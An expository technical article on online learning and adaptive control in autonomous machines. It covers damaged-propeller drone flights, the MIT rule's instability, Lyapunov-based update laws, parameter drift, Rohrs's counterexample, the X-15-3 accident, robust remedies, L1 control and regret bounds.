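# Online learning in autonomous systems: stability, risk and hostile input

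## What does it mean for a machine to learn while it operates?

Online learning means updating a model or policy from each new observation while a system is in use. A policy is the rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does. Robots, aircraft, vehicles and software agents can all learn online. The theory comes from machine learning and adaptive control, two fields that developed in parallel. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers that adjust their own parameters. The idea dates back to at least 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender wrote that an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021).

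A quadrotor, a drone with four fixed propellers, stays level by balancing the thrust of its motors. Its controller relies on a given motor speed producing a given thrust. If part of one propeller breaks off, this no longer holds for that motor, and the drone tips towards it. *L1Quad* (2023) reports flight tests of a drone with a quarter of one propeller cut away. The drone could not hold a hover until its adaptive controller was switched on, and it began to oscillate again when the controller was switched off. It crashed when flown in a slow circle without adaptation.

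*From Propeller Damage Estimation and Adaptation to Fault Tolerant Control* (Mao, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) used the same family of methods, L1 adaptive control. Onboard software repeatedly predicts the drone's velocity and rotation a moment ahead, compares the prediction with the measurement, and uses the difference to estimate the unexplained force and turning moment, six numbers in all. The controller then adds a correction to cancel the part it can act on, smoothing it to keep sensor noise out of the motor commands. With a propeller that had lost 40% of its thrust, the root-mean-square error along one axis of a slow elliptical flight was 3 cm with adaptation and 45 cm without. At 60% loss, the drone was unstable outside a hover without adaptation, and the error rose to 36 cm even with it. No correction helps once it requires more than the motors can deliver.

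Mao and colleagues set the drone to switch controllers when the estimated loss reaches 50%. The second controller shuts the bad propeller down and lets the drone spin. When they slowed one motor in flight to mimic an 80% loss, the estimate reached 50% in 0.15 seconds, during which a body in free fall drops only about 11 cm. That is quick enough to be useful, but a slowed motor is a simpler fault than a blade snapping in flight, which would also change the propeller's torque and shake the sensors.

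### Training before use, and its limits

Developers train most learning machines in advance and freeze them before use. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for fast drones, which is to train a policy in simulation, vary the simulated physics at random so that training covers many slightly different drones, and leave the policy fixed in flight. The resulting policy tolerates moderate errors in the model, but its performance can drop badly when real conditions fall outside the simulated range.

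Widening the range of conditions covered in advance helps only up to a point. Damage comes in too many combinations of place and severity, and each may coincide with a new payload, a weak battery or a gust. Wear is hard to sample because it can build up unseen. In the flight experiments of *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), a quadrotor with 10% blade damage flew so much like an intact one that the weakness was not apparent from its performance. Nobody can record terrain that no robot has yet crossed. Opponents are harder still to cover, because their behaviour depends on what the machine does, and some of the relevant data therefore do not exist until it is operating. A fixed policy that must survive every case also needs wide safety margins, and Ren and colleagues argue that these make it slow in ordinary cases.

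The case for learning during operation is strongest for faults that designers did not anticipate. If they can name a failure beforehand, they can prepare for it. For example, the drone in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) used fault detection and a reconfigured controller to keep following a figure-of-eight path after losing a whole propeller in flight. In a related test, in which a propeller struck a sponge, detection took no more than 27 milliseconds.

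### What the machine can update

One obvious part to update during operation is the dynamics model, which predicts how the machine will respond to a command. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), researchers loaded a quadrotor with a payload that raised its mass by 35%. The system adapted 100 parameters, about 1% of the weights in its neural network. The drone then reached its intended height of 1 m in about 7 seconds, whereas without adaptation it stayed too low.

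A learner can also change the policy. Ren and colleagues update both the dynamics model and the policy. Each round takes about 3 seconds for the model and 6 for the policy, while the existing policy keeps issuing 50 commands a second. The system learns from batches of recent flight data, so it is a borderline case of online learning. After they clipped the propeller tips, a single update of the model sharply reduced the tracking error. The computation ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so small drones do not yet learn this way on their own outdoors.

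A perception network, which turns camera images into objects and distances, may need to adjust to fog or a dirty lens, but nobody labels the images during a flight. Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Its weakness is that, without labels, there is no direct way to check whether the updates make the network more accurate.

The machine may also update its safety margin, the distance it keeps from its limits. The margin may belong to a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action when that action could take the machine out of the safe set, the states that designers accept as safe. Updating a margin deserves more suspicion than updating a model, because a wrong model makes the machine fly poorly, while shrinking the margin by mistake removes the protection against a wrong model.

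Finally, a system can learn through memory, without any change to its network's weights. The drone policy in *MAVEN* (2026) compensates for added mass or lost thrust only by passing its recent flight history through a context encoder, a network that condenses the history into a description of the current dynamics. Similarly, a software agent can keep written notes on what worked. If it retrieves them the following week, they change its behaviour as surely as retraining would.

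### The closed loop

In ordinary online prediction, a mistake does not affect the next input. A program that forecasts a city's electricity demand may be badly wrong about Monday, but its error does not change Tuesday's weather. A controller's mistakes do affect its later inputs, because its estimate determines the action, the action moves the machine, and the controller then observes and learns from the machine's new state. This circuit is called the closed loop.

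Suppose the drone's model overestimates the thrust of a damaged propeller. The controller then sets the motor speed too low, and that corner of the drone drops. The next measurements come from a tilted, sliding drone in airflow that the model may describe even less well, so the bad estimate has produced bad data for the next update.

In *Regret Analysis*, Gibson and Acharya (2025) trace much of the difference between the two parent fields, online regression and adaptive control, to whether the inputs depend on the learner's previous estimates. In online regression, which fits a prediction rule to a stream of examples, they do not, so theorists can reasonably assume from the start that the inputs stay within fixed limits. In adaptive control the inputs do depend on those estimates, so theorists must prove that they stay within limits. The standard aims in adaptive control are therefore to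 show that every changing state and parameter stays bounded, and that the gap between the machine's behaviour and a reference behaviour shrinks to zero, or at least to within a bounded region.

The loop also causes a less obvious problem. When a controller works well, the system's behaviour varies little, so the data it produces tells the learner little. The drone in *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024) had to generate more informative data, because it starts with no values for the 52 parameters that its controller needs. In 57 launches, a conventional controller sent the drone 3.5 to 4 m up with a random spin and let the motors run down. The new software then had 450 milliseconds to put each motor through a burst of commands and fit the parameters before it took over. It stabilised the drone's attitude every time.

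In the run that Blaha and colleagues plot, the estimates for three of the four motors failed to settle while those motors idled before the burst. The model still fitted everything observed so far, including the measured rotation, but control based on it would have been impossible. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model is fit to act on, at least when the machine has been doing very little.

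In control theory, persistent excitation means input that varies enough, for long enough, to reveal every unknown parameter. Such input can be dangerous. On a small drone, less than 100 milliseconds of extreme motor input can cause a spin too fast for the gyroscope to measure, after which the drone loses track of its attitude and cannot recover. To prevent this, Blaha and colleagues' software cut each burst short when the gyroscope reading came too near the limit. Feldbaum described the general dilemma in 1960 and called it dual control. An action must probe the system to identify it, but must also be cautious enough to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix of probing and caution the grand goal of adaptive control. Machine-learning researchers call the same tension the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

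### Noise, disturbance, drift and attack

The data are also imperfect in ways that the learner's own actions don't cause. Four kinds of imperfection matter, and they differ in how each can distort the data.

Random noise is sometimes large, but it does not stay in one direction for long, so averaging helps. A common assumption, used in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), is that noise has zero mean and a fixed variance, given everything that has happened so far. Under that paper's assumptions, learning can bring the long-run average of the squared tracking error close to this variance but never below it.

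A bounded disturbance is an outside influence, such as wind, that stays below a stated size. Below that limit it can vary in any way or push steadily in one direction, and averaging does not remove a steady push. When Mao and colleagues aimed a 3 m/s fan at an undamaged hovering drone, their estimator put the propeller damage at around 20%. The correction may still have been sound, since a drone has to counter an unexpected force whatever its cause, but a maintenance decision based on the false diagnosis would have been wrong.

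Natural drift is an unintended change in the machine or its surroundings, such as a battery running down, a bearing wearing or winter arriving. The technical term is non-stationarity, which means that the process generating the data changes over time. Drift can become large over time, and old data then hinders learning. One remedy is to forget old data. The estimator in the launch experiments discounts past errors so fast that their weight falls by 63% in 0.2 seconds. That suits a falling drone, but a learner with so short a memory is more affected by noise because it has few observations to average.

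Poisoning means feeding a learner false or chosen data to change what it learns. An adversary can study the update rule, keep each false reading small enough to pass for noise, and push the learner in whichever direction does the most harm. It may also do nothing for months, which is one reason a clean record is poor evidence that no adversary is present.

Control theorists often use "adversarial" for something milder than a deliberate attack. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) uses it for disturbances that may take any values up to a fixed size. A guarantee on those terms covers a malicious push within the limit but not a forged sensor reading, because the controller in the paper's equations acts on the true state.

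### Stability, retention, regret and risk

Stability and retention are two of the measures of how well a learner is doing. Stability means that the system's state and learned parameters stay bounded when disturbances are bounded. A stable drone may wobble, but its position and internal estimates don't drift without limit. Retention means keeping earlier skills while learning new ones. A drone that adapts to a heavy parcel but can no longer fly empty has failed at retention, even if it flies steadily with the parcel.

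Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, where loss is a numerical score for how badly each step went. The comparison allows for hard conditions, since a gale raises both losses. The benchmark varies between papers. *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret* (2023) compares the learner with a controller given the dynamics from the outset, while *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) uses the best resting state that a controller from a certain class could have reached. Regret figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

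Risk concerns rare, very bad outcomes. One measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of flights.

None of the four implies the others in general, because stability concerns limits on the system's values, retention concerns old tasks, regret is a running total, and risk depends on the worst cases. Karapetyan and colleagues construct a controller that meets a bound on its regret even though the closed loop is unstable. The cost in their example gives later steps less and less weight, so the growing state adds little to the total. They also prove that, for linear systems under stated conditions, such a bound does imply stability if the cost always reflects the size of the state. Whether low regret is evidence of stability can therefore depend on how loss is defined.

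### A system with one unknown number

A very small system contains most of these difficulties:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, for instance how far a machine is from where it should be. The controller chooses the action u(t), and w(t) is any outside disturbance. The number a, which the learner does not know, determines how much of the present state carries over to the next step. If a is between −1 and 1, the state decays to zero on its own when nothing disturbs it. If a is larger than 1, a small error grows at every step until the controller corrects it.

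This is the one-dimensional version of the linear system that Gibson and Acharya discuss, in which whole tables of numbers are unknown. Mathematicians still work on close relatives of this simple-looking system. *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics* (2024) treats a one-dimensional system with a single unknown *a*, where the controller starts with a prior belief about *a*, only limits on it, or no information about it. The paper gives optimal strategies for the first two cases and a strategy that comes arbitrarily close to optimal for the third.

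The learner sees x(t), chooses u(t) and then sees x(t+1), which combines the effects of a and w. When x(t) is close to zero, so is a·x(t), and the learner can infer almost nothing about a from the next observation. The same equation can describe a machine that wears out, if a changes slowly with time, or a machine under attack, if someone else picks w or tampers with the reading of x.

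## Why can learning make a stable machine unstable?

A learning controller can start with correct settings and learn wrong ones. Because it uses these settings to control the machine, the errors then affect how the machine moves. Engineers ran into this problem soon after they flew the first adaptive controllers, and much of adaptive control theory since then has been a response to it.

### The MIT rule

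In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed an adaptive controller that compares the machine's output with the output of a reference model, a simulated machine that responds the way the designers want. The gap between the two outputs is the tracking error, e. The controller has an adjustable parameter θ, for example a gain, which sets how strongly it reacts. What became known as the MIT rule changes θ in the direction that reduces the squared error:

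rate of change of θ = −k · e · (∂e/∂θ)

Here k sets the speed of learning, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when θ changes slightly. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Gibson and Acharya note that Widrow and Hoff used it to train a pattern classifier a year after Whitaker's work.

The rule works well if a change in θ affects the error at once. Real machines respond late, so the controller keeps adjusting θ in the same direction after it has adjusted it enough. Engineers measure this delay as phase lag, the fraction of an oscillation's cycle by which the response trails its cause. At a lag of 180 degrees, half a cycle, a correction arrives when the opposite correction is due. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that researchers soon found the MIT rule could cause instability, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

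A standard example makes the limit exact. Suppose that the output y obeys y″ + a₁y′ + a₂y = θr, where r is a constant command, a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers, and each prime means a rate of change. Let the reference output be a constant, yₘ. The MIT rule then changes θ at the rate −γ·e·yₘ, where γ is the learning speed, and the two equations combine into

e‴ + a₁e″ + a₂e′ + γ·r·yₘ·e = 0

The error decays to zero only if γ·r·yₘ is smaller than a₁·a₂. Since yₘ is proportional to r, doubling the command quadruples γ·r·yₘ. A controller that adapts smoothly to small commands may therefore become unstable when a pilot gives a larger one, even with the same tuning. If the machine had a single lag, with no y″ term, this limit would not exist.

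### The Lyapunov repair

During the 1960s several researchers designed update rules by first choosing a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of error whose decrease along every trajectory proves stability, and then looking for a rule that made it decrease. The MIT rule is meant to reduce only the tracking error, whereas a Lyapunov function for an adaptive system also includes the error in the parameters.

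Gibson and Acharya give a short proof of this kind for online regression, following a 1980 argument by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines. With one parameter, the learner receives an input x(t) and an output y(t) = θ·x(t), where θ is fixed but unknown. Its estimate is θ̂(t), its prediction is θ̂(t)·x(t), and its prediction error e(t) is the prediction minus the output. If δ(t) = θ̂(t) − θ is the parameter error, then e(t) = δ(t)·x(t). The normalised gradient update is

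θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) − α·e(t)·x(t) / (m + x(t)²)

where α lies between 0 and 2 and m is positive. The division by m + x(t)² is the normalisation. It stops a large input from causing an overshoot.

Take V(t) = δ(t)² as the Lyapunov function. Subtracting θ from both sides of the update gives the next parameter error, and squaring that gives V(t+1). The product δ(t)·x(t) appears in the result and equals e(t), so the change in V simplifies to

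V(t+1) − V(t) = −α·e(t)²/(m + x(t)²) · [2 − α·x(t)²/(m + x(t)²)]

The fraction inside the bracket is less than 1, so the bracket is greater than 2 − α, which is positive. V therefore never increases, and the estimate never moves further from the true value than it was at the start.

V cannot fall below zero, so its decreases over time add up to at most its initial value, V(1). If the input never exceeds some size X, the sum of the squared prediction errors is therefore at most (m + X²)·V(1)/(α(2 − α)). An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so the prediction error goes to zero.

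With α = 1, m = 1, inputs no larger than 1 and an initial parameter error of 3, the sum is at most 18, so the prediction error exceeds 0.1 on fewer than 1,800 steps. But those steps may come after a year of near-perfect prediction, if that is when an informative input first arrives.

The proof assumes bounded inputs, but a controller has to keep its inputs bounded through its own actions. In the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) from the previous section, suppose the controller tries to cancel the carry-over by choosing u(t) = −â(t)·x(t), where â(t) is its estimate of a. Without a disturbance, the next state is then exactly minus the prediction error. By the argument above, e(t)²/(m + x(t)²) shrinks to zero even without a bound on x, so x(t+1)² becomes an ever smaller fraction of m + x(t)². The state therefore stays bounded and goes to zero, which means learning has stabilised the machine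 even if a was greater than 1.

The step size in this proof depends on the current input and does not shrink over time, whereas the usual proof of a square-root regret bound uses shrinking steps. Gibson and Acharya attribute the difference to researchers' first goals: those in control try to bound the parameter error, while those in online learning try to bound the accumulated loss.

### Good predictions from wrong parameters

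The proof does not guarantee that the estimate converges to the true value of a. If the state goes to zero, so does the information about a, and the estimate can stop changing while it is still wrong. With two parameters, the estimates can stay wrong even when the inputs are large. If two inputs are always equal, the output depends only on the sum of their parameters, so estimates of 1 and 5 predict as well as 3 and 3. Wrong estimates with the correct sum cause prediction errors only when the inputs differ.

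An input is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number β such that, in every window of T steps, the squared input along each direction in parameter space adds up to at least β. Gibson and Acharya state that, without disturbances, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the parameter error to shrink exponentially from any starting point.

The condition requires only that β be positive, but its size matters a great deal in practice. A constant input of 0.01 to a one-parameter learner meets the condition, yet with α = m = 1, each step removes only about a ten-thousandth of the remaining parameter error. At 50 updates a second, removing 63% of the error takes more than three minutes.

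### Drift and bursting

So far the learner has had clean data. With a bounded disturbance d(t), the data become y(t) = θ·x(t) + d(t), and the change in V gains the term −2α·e(t)·d(t)/(m + x(t)²). This term is positive whenever the prediction error and the disturbance have opposite signs. If the error is also smaller in magnitude than the disturbance, the new term outweighs the old ones and V increases. The learner's estimate then moves away from θ, because the update uses the disturbance as if it were information about θ.

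Suppose θ is 2, and x and d are held at 0.01 and 0.1. The learner stops updating when its prediction matches the output, at θ̂ = θ + d/x = 12. The prediction error is then zero, so an engineer who watches only the predictions sees a learner that has converged, even though the parameter error is 10. If x then rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by 9.9.

The problem gets worse if the input fades, because the parameter can then grow without limit even though the input and disturbance are bounded. If x(t) shrinks as 1/√t, every window of fixed length eventually contains almost no squared input, so persistent excitation fails. With the same constant disturbance d and α = m = 1, the parameter error grows roughly as (2/3)·d·√t and reaches about 67 after a million steps, while the prediction error settles at a third of the disturbance.

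In a closed loop the drift eventually reaches the machine. Take the controller that cancels the carry-over, start it with exactly the right estimate, and apply a constant disturbance of 0.1. The controller expects a next state of zero and observes a positive one, so the learner raises â. If â exceeds a by δ, the state obeys

x(t+1) = −δ·x(t) + 0.1

and settles near 0.1/(1 + δ). As the estimate gets worse, the state moves closer to its target, from 0.1 down to 0.05, and a performance monitor would record an improvement. After about 235 steps δ passes 1. From there any small wobble changes sign at each step and grows.

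The swings then supply the missing information. Successive states now have opposite signs, which reverses the direction of the update, and a few large errors pull the estimate back. Once the swings die out, they no longer supply that information, and the estimate starts to drift again. Control engineers call these recurring outbreaks bursting. With a disturbance ten times smaller, the first outbreak takes about 23,000 steps to appear, a hundred times as long, so a 20,000-step test would miss it.

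### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controller were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the plant (the machine under control), including its relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between command and output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) objected in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no real plant meets this assumption. Every machine has fast motions that its model omits, such as bending of the structure or delay in an actuator, and these add lag at high frequencies.

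Rohrs and colleagues traced the danger to a sequence shared by all the update rules they examined, which multiply two signals, integrate the product and multiply again. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average. Integrating that average gives a ramp, so the parameter can grow without limit even though both signals stay bounded. They proved that the update has this property, which is called infinite gain.

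The simulations in the 1982 paper contained errors, which other researchers pointed out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, corrected them. In standard notation, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time, the plant was

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's design included the left-hand factor, a simple lag with a time constant of one second. It left out the right-hand factor, a well-damped motion about fifteen times faster, which most engineers would have felt safe leaving out. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. At their starting values, the system was stable when adaptation was linearised, that is, approximated for small errors.

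At 16.1 radians per second, the plant with its starting gains had a phase lag of 180 degrees. When the command was a small constant plus a large sine wave at that frequency, the output oscillation and the gains grew steadily until the system became violently unstable. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second, where the lag was 133 degrees, did not make it unstable.

That experiment is somewhat contrived, since the researchers chose the worst frequency and made the wave large to keep the simulation short. A designer can also keep such commands away from the controller. The results for disturbances are harder to dismiss. In one test, the researchers held the command at 2 and added a sine wave of size 0.5 to the output, at the apparently harmless frequency of 8 radians per second. The tracking error seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the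 loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3, with the command at zero, also made the loop unstable after a long quiet period.

Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varied inversely with the square of the part of the disturbance that remained at the output. The same is true of the one-number system above. In both, the disturbance enters the update twice, through the error and through the signal that multiplies it. They also simulated a plant whose fast motion was less well damped, with a disturbance of only 0.1. The gain drifted more slowly but had less far to drift before the system became unstable, so instability came at about the same time.

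Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. That was a fair judgment of the algorithms of the time, because their proofs were correct but relied on assumptions that did not hold for real machines. The researchers proved the infinite gain, but their case that it leads to instability relies on what they called somewhat heuristic arguments, backed by simulation. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places Rohrs's example at the start of robust adaptive control, the work on update rules that tolerate disturbances and unmodelled motion.

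### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller had played a part in a fatal accident fifteen years before that paper. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up during descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, this was the only aerospace flight accident up to then to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

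The MH-96 monitored the aircraft for oscillation in the frequency range where instability was likely, according to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky. It raised its gains while there was none and cut them when oscillation appeared. This kept the gains close to the highest stable value as air density changed. The system did not use the MIT rule or estimate any parameters of the aircraft. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional systems, especially during re-entry.

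*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr, is the most useful account of the accident and has a timeline to the second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required the probe to be tested under flight conditions before it was installed. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre the aircraft banked further than intended and began to yaw slowly to the right.

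Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces to work. He did not correct the yaw. His attitude display had two modes, and his control movements suggest he mistook one for the other. Ground controllers kept telling him the flight looked good. He reported a spin at 10:34:01.

The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. The oscillation drove the control surfaces back and forth through their full travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the loads from this oscillation.

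The adaptive controller therefore contributed more to the break-up than to the loss of control that preceded it. The electrical fault began the sequence and, according to Barshi and colleagues, left Adams without reliable control while it lasted. They also criticize the MH-96's design because it let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to the left-hand stick. The evidence suggests that he forgot while under an extremely heavy workload, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

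The pilot's supposed disorientation is the weakest part of the traditional story. The official accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of position or motion. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it impaired him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. That finding doesn't cover the spin, but a pilot can misread a display with two modes without having vertigo. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions.

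Later accounts in control theory often reduce all this to a crash with a badly founded adaptive controller. Gibson and Acharya's paper does so in one sentence before turning to the robust methods that followed. Dydek and colleagues attempt a full simulation, but they represent the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their model does not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completes the flight in the same simulation, and they conclude from this that such a controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely. The simulation shows that the new design can cope with a weakened control surface, but it does not test the design against false instrument readings, a misread display or a ground crew that missed the warnings.

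### Robust update laws

The remedies for drift change the update so that a disturbance cannot push the parameters arbitrarily far. Each requires some advance knowledge and reduces accuracy or speed. The regression example, where the true θ is 2 and the uncorrected estimate is 12, shows how large these losses are.

That example already includes normalisation, so normalisation does not prevent drift. It keeps a large input from producing an unstable step. A larger m makes the learner take smaller steps, but it also slows learning from small inputs, which is already slow.

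A dead zone stops the update when the prediction error is too small to distinguish from a disturbance. If the disturbance never exceeds D, the Lyapunov calculation guarantees that V will not increase if the learner updates only on errors of at least 2D/(2 − α). With α = 1 and D = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A learner that starts at the correct value of 2 now stays there, because the disturbance alone produces an error of only 0.1. A learner that starts at zero also stays at zero, because its error is only 0.12. The designer must know D, because drift returns if the guess is too low and the machine does not adapt to real changes if it is too high.

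Projection keeps the parameter estimate within a range chosen to contain the true value. If an update would take the estimate outside the range, projection sets it to the nearest point in the range. This cannot increase the parameter error if the range does contain the true value and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the range stays inside it. For example, if the designer knows that θ lies between 0 and 4, an estimate that drifts upward stops at 4. The estimate can still drift within the range, so the range must be narrow enough that every value in it is safe.

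In the one-number control system, that means a range less than 1 wide, so that â can never be wrong by 1. But a fixed controller set to the midpoint would be stable over any range less than 2 wide. Projection therefore makes learning safe there only when the machine could have been stable without learning, and the benefit of learning is a smaller error. More elaborate designs can do better. For linear plants whose states can all be measured, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a smoothed form of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics. When the parameter is on the boundary, the closed loop behaves as a linear system, which lets them drop a restriction on the plant's starting state.

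Leakage, also called sigma-modification, subtracts a small fraction σ of the estimate at every step. It is equivalent to the regularisation that machine-learning engineers use to keep network weights small. In the example, with α = m = 1 and σ = 0.001, the estimate settles near 1.1 instead of 12. When the disturbance stops, however, the leak still pulls the estimate towards zero, and the input is too weak to counteract it, so the estimate falls to about 0.18. A machine with this update therefore loses its correct settings during quiet periods.

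Gibson and Acharya describe a switched version that leaks only when the estimate is outside a known set. They prove that all signals stay bounded, provided that the inputs and the disturbance are bounded and m is larger than both 1 and the bound on the disturbance. While the estimate is inside the set, it no longer shrinks towards zero. However, the proof no longer shows that the prediction error goes to zero. With all these methods, designers have to accept a residual error if the disturbance persists.

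Engineers can also keep the original update law and vary the command enough to maintain persistent excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov list this as the main alternative to changing the update law. This approach suits a machine on a test stand better than one carrying passengers, and the excitation has to be strong relative to the disturbance.

When a control surface is already at the end of its travel, part of the tracking error comes from that actuator limit. This part needs separate treatment, because a learner that adapts to it will adjust the controller wrongly. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 calculates the error caused by the limit and adapts only to the rest.

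### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, the method behind the damaged-propeller flights in the previous section, instead changes its estimates very quickly and uses a low-pass filter to remove the fast variations from the correction. It is named after the L1 norm, which measures how much a system can amplify a bounded signal and appears in the method's stability condition.

A filter's effect on stability depends on where it is placed. Rohrs and colleagues studied update rules that feed an integrator, and in their 1983 paper they rejected filtering the plant's output or the error before the update. Filtering the output did not improve stability, and filtering the error only moved the dangerous frequency lower. In L1 control, the filter comes after the estimator and acts on the command itself, so the estimate can change fast without exciting the machine's unmodelled motion. However, the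 controller cannot cancel a disturbance that varies faster than the filter allows. A filter with a wider bandwidth lets the controller cancel more of the wind but leaves less margin for lag.

Control theorists disagree about what the adaptive part adds. The one-number system makes the issue concrete. Let the controller treat a·x + w as a single unknown push. One step later it can calculate that push exactly, as the new state minus the last command. Suppose that the filter moves the command a fixed fraction c of the way towards cancelling the latest push. The algebra then reduces to

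u(t) = u(t−1) − c·x(t)

This is integral control, a fixed linear rule that engineers used long before L1 control existed. It no longer contains an estimate of a. It cannot stabilise a system in which a is greater than 1, whatever the value of c, so such a machine would also need an ordinary stabilising controller underneath it.

Critics argue that L1 control with very fast estimation is in effect a fixed linear controller, that the filter reduces tracking accuracy, and that very high adaptation rates are hard to compute reliably. Supporters value L1 control because designers can choose the speed of estimation separately from the robustness margin, and because it bounds the error both just after a change and in the long run.

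For the simplified system above, the algebra supports the critics' description of the controller. The controller is still useful, since the drones with damaged propellers clearly flew better with it than without it. Settling the dispute would require comparing it with a well-tuned integral controller on the same damaged drone, whereas these flights only compared L1 control switched on with L1 control switched off. The fast estimators in those flights also store very little, so they avoid the slow drift that Rohrs and colleagues found but retain almost nothing from one gust to the next.

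## What does a regret guarantee promise when conditions change?

The stability proofs in the last section establish limits on how far a machine's state and parameters can move. Online learning theorists usually prove a limit on regret instead. Gibson and Acharya trace this measure to work by Blackwell and Hannan in the 1950s on repeated games against nature.

### The gradient-descent bound

At each step t the learner chooses a parameter θ̂(t) from a set Θ, then observes a loss function ℓₜ and incurs the loss ℓₜ(θ̂(t)). Its regret after T steps is

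Reg(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θ̂(t)) − Σ ℓₜ(θ*)

where both sums run over all T steps and the comparator, θ*, is the single choice in Θ with the lowest total loss.

The standard bound needs three assumptions. The set Θ is convex, and no two of its points are further apart than D. Every loss function is convex, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. Its slope never exceeds G. Projected online gradient descent takes a step downhill and then applies the projection described in the last section:

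θ̂(t+1) = the point of Θ nearest to θ̂(t) − η(t)·g(t)

Here g(t) is the slope of ℓₜ at θ̂(t), and the step size η(t) is D/(G√t), which shrinks over time.

The proof follows the distance between θ̂(t) and θ*. As before, projection cannot increase this distance, because θ* is itself in Θ. Squaring the update therefore gives

|θ̂(t+1) − θ*|² ≤ |θ̂(t) − θ*|² − 2η(t)·g(t)·(θ̂(t) − θ*) + η(t)²·G²

Since the loss never dips below its tangent at θ̂(t), the excess loss ℓₜ(θ̂(t)) − ℓₜ(θ*) is at most g(t)·(θ̂(t) − θ*). Substituting this and dividing by η(t) gives

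2 × (excess loss at step t) ≤ (|θ̂(t) − θ*|² − |θ̂(t+1) − θ*|²)/η(t) + η(t)·G²

Now add up all the steps. Most of the distance terms cancel, and because no distance exceeds D, what remains is at most D²/η(T), which is GD√T. The sum of 1/√t up to T is at most 2√T, so the terms in G² add up to at most 2GD√T. Twice the regret is therefore at most 3GD√T, and

Reg(T) ≤ 1.5·G·D·√T

With G = D = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 150, or 0.015 a step. The average tends to zero as T grows, which is why theorists call such algorithms "no-regret". But suppose the learner chooses between two routes, θ is the probability of taking one of them, and a crash counts as a loss of 1. The bound then allows 150 more crashes, on average over the learner's random choices, than the better route would have caused. These extra crashes need not be spread out, so all 150 could come in the last 150 steps. Over a million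 steps, the bound allows 1,500.

### Dynamic and adaptive regret

A small regret also means little if the comparator does badly. Suppose the wind blows from the left for 5,000 steps and from the right for the next 5,000. The correct controller setting is 0, then 1, and the loss at each step is the distance from the correct setting. Every fixed setting between 0 and 1 loses 5,000 in total. A learner that stays at 0.5 therefore has zero regret, although it is wrong by half the range at every step.

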